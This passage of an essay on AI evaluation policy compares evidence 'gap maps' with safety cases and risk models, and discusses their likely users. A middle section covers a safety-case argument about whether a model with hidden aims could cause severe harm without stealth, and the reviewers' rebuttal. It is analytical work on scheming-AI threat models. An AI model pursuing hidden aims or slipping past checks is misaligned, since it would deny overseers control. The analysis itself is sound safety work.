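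The most serious objection is that a map could turn into a compliance checklist. A company that knows a regulator counts filled cells has an incentive to run the cheapest test in each row. Engineers have seen this happen with safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes "paper safety", where the document becomes a bureaucratic exercise that rubber-stamps a decision. The paper also discusses AI alignment researcher Greenblatt's criticism that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead.

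Map-makers can't dismiss this as misuse, because White lists checklists among the products maps can lead to. Quality ratings would help a little, though companies would then aim for high ratings. A better protection is for regulators to use the map to decide what to ask about, and never to accept a filled cell as the answer. It is hard to predict whether regulators would stick to that.

### Starting from a claim or a hazard

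Unlike a map, which starts from the tests that exist, a safety case starts from a claim and works back to the evidence needed to support it, so it can expose a missing argument as well as a missing test.

DeepMind first argued that a model with hidden aims would need both situational awareness and the stealth of a top human expert to cause severe harm, and then that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of them. Barrett and colleagues disputed the first claim by citing two accidents. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and in 2012, a bad software release cost the trading firm Knight Capital over $460 million in 45 minutes. Neither accident required stealth, only access to an important system and a failure of the usual checks.

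The CrowdStrike example is convincing. The Knight Capital example is less so, because the loss was well below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe financial harm. Either way, a gap map would not have revealed that the doubtful part of the argument was whether stealth was necessary at all. It would have shown only that there were plenty of stealth tests.

Safety cases also have an obvious weakness, which is that the developer picks the claim. The reviewers couldn't establish what DeepMind meant by severe harm, or whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google. Feakins and colleagues complain that AI developers tend to write the case only after the model is finished. They point out that an aircraft is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and that test flights are only part of the argument. They want AI developers to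 begin by identifying hazards and to maintain the case until the system is retired.

A risk model traces the path from a hazard to a harm. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes a chain of events that includes the conditions the hazard needs, what people and systems do, and the points where a safeguard might work or fail. Unlike a map, a risk model can show which missing fact matters most.

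Suppose criminals ask a chatbot to plan 100,000 scams a year. It helps with 10 to 20 per cent of them, and 0.1 to 10 per cent of those succeed. The number of successful scams could then be from 10 to 2,000, a 200-fold range. A perfect refusal test would establish how often the chatbot helps, but the range would still be 100-fold. A perfect study of victims, measuring how often the scams succeed, would reduce it to twofold. A gap map might show neither cell as a priority, or might leave out the study of victims because it doesn't test a model.

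The numbers are hard to get. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes the quantitative version of this work as in its infancy. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, concludes that no single research tradition is enough to handle the risks of advanced AI. A chain that omits the route by which harm actually occurs will also give a precise but wrong answer.

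A safety case, preferably with an outside review, is better than a map for deciding whether to release a particular model. A risk model, even a rough one, is better for deciding which uncertainty to reduce about a known danger. A map is best for comparing many dangers at once and finding what others have already built. It can also inform safety cases and risk models. For example, a reviewer can use it to find relevant tests that a developer left out of its safety case.

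### Who would use a map in 2026

People use "evaluation gap" to mean different things. In 2024, Apollo Research used it for a shortage of good tests compared with what important decisions require, and expected the shortage to grow as models became more capable. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, a 2026 post on the OECD's website, focuses more on the problem that test results often fail to predict how AI performs in the real world. Empty cells would show some of the shortage Apollo described, but the problem in the OECD post can exist even in a full row, which is another reason to give realism a column.

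The roadmap recommends adapting tests to different languages and uses, testing throughout a system's life, training qualified examiners, matching tests to each company's role, and involving many groups in test design. These recommendations are sensible but general, and the post carries a disclaimer that it doesn't necessarily reflect the OECD's views. The post is more useful as a list of who is doing the testing.

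Regulators applying the EU Code of Practice are the most obvious users of a gap map. Prandi and colleagues conclude that public benchmarks can't provide enough evidence for the Code on their own, so a regulator needs to know what other evidence to request. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) already sorts benchmark results by the Code's risks. It shows which benchmarks are behind each score and lets users change how it combines them. A gap map could add trials, red teaming and the risks with no results to display.

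Government institutes have access that other map-makers lack. According to the OECD post, 11 jurisdictions, including the EU, India and Singapore, have set up AI safety institutes or similar bodies. The American institute has voluntary testing agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI. An institute that has seen a private test could confirm that the test exists without revealing the questions or the score, and map-makers could mark the cell "tested privately".

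Funders probably have the most to gain, because they choose between dangers and can wait for the answer. Apollo Research estimated that running a test is often only about a tenth of the total work, with most of the rest going into building it, so paying for a duplicate is an expensive mistake. *Advancing interactive evidence maps* describes a British map of drug and alcohol services that shows the research on each type of service next to the services available, which took considerable time and money. An AI version could also help funders by showing existing tests next to the ones developers report using. If a sound test of emotional dependence existed and no company ran it, the money would be better spent on getting companies to use it than on building another.
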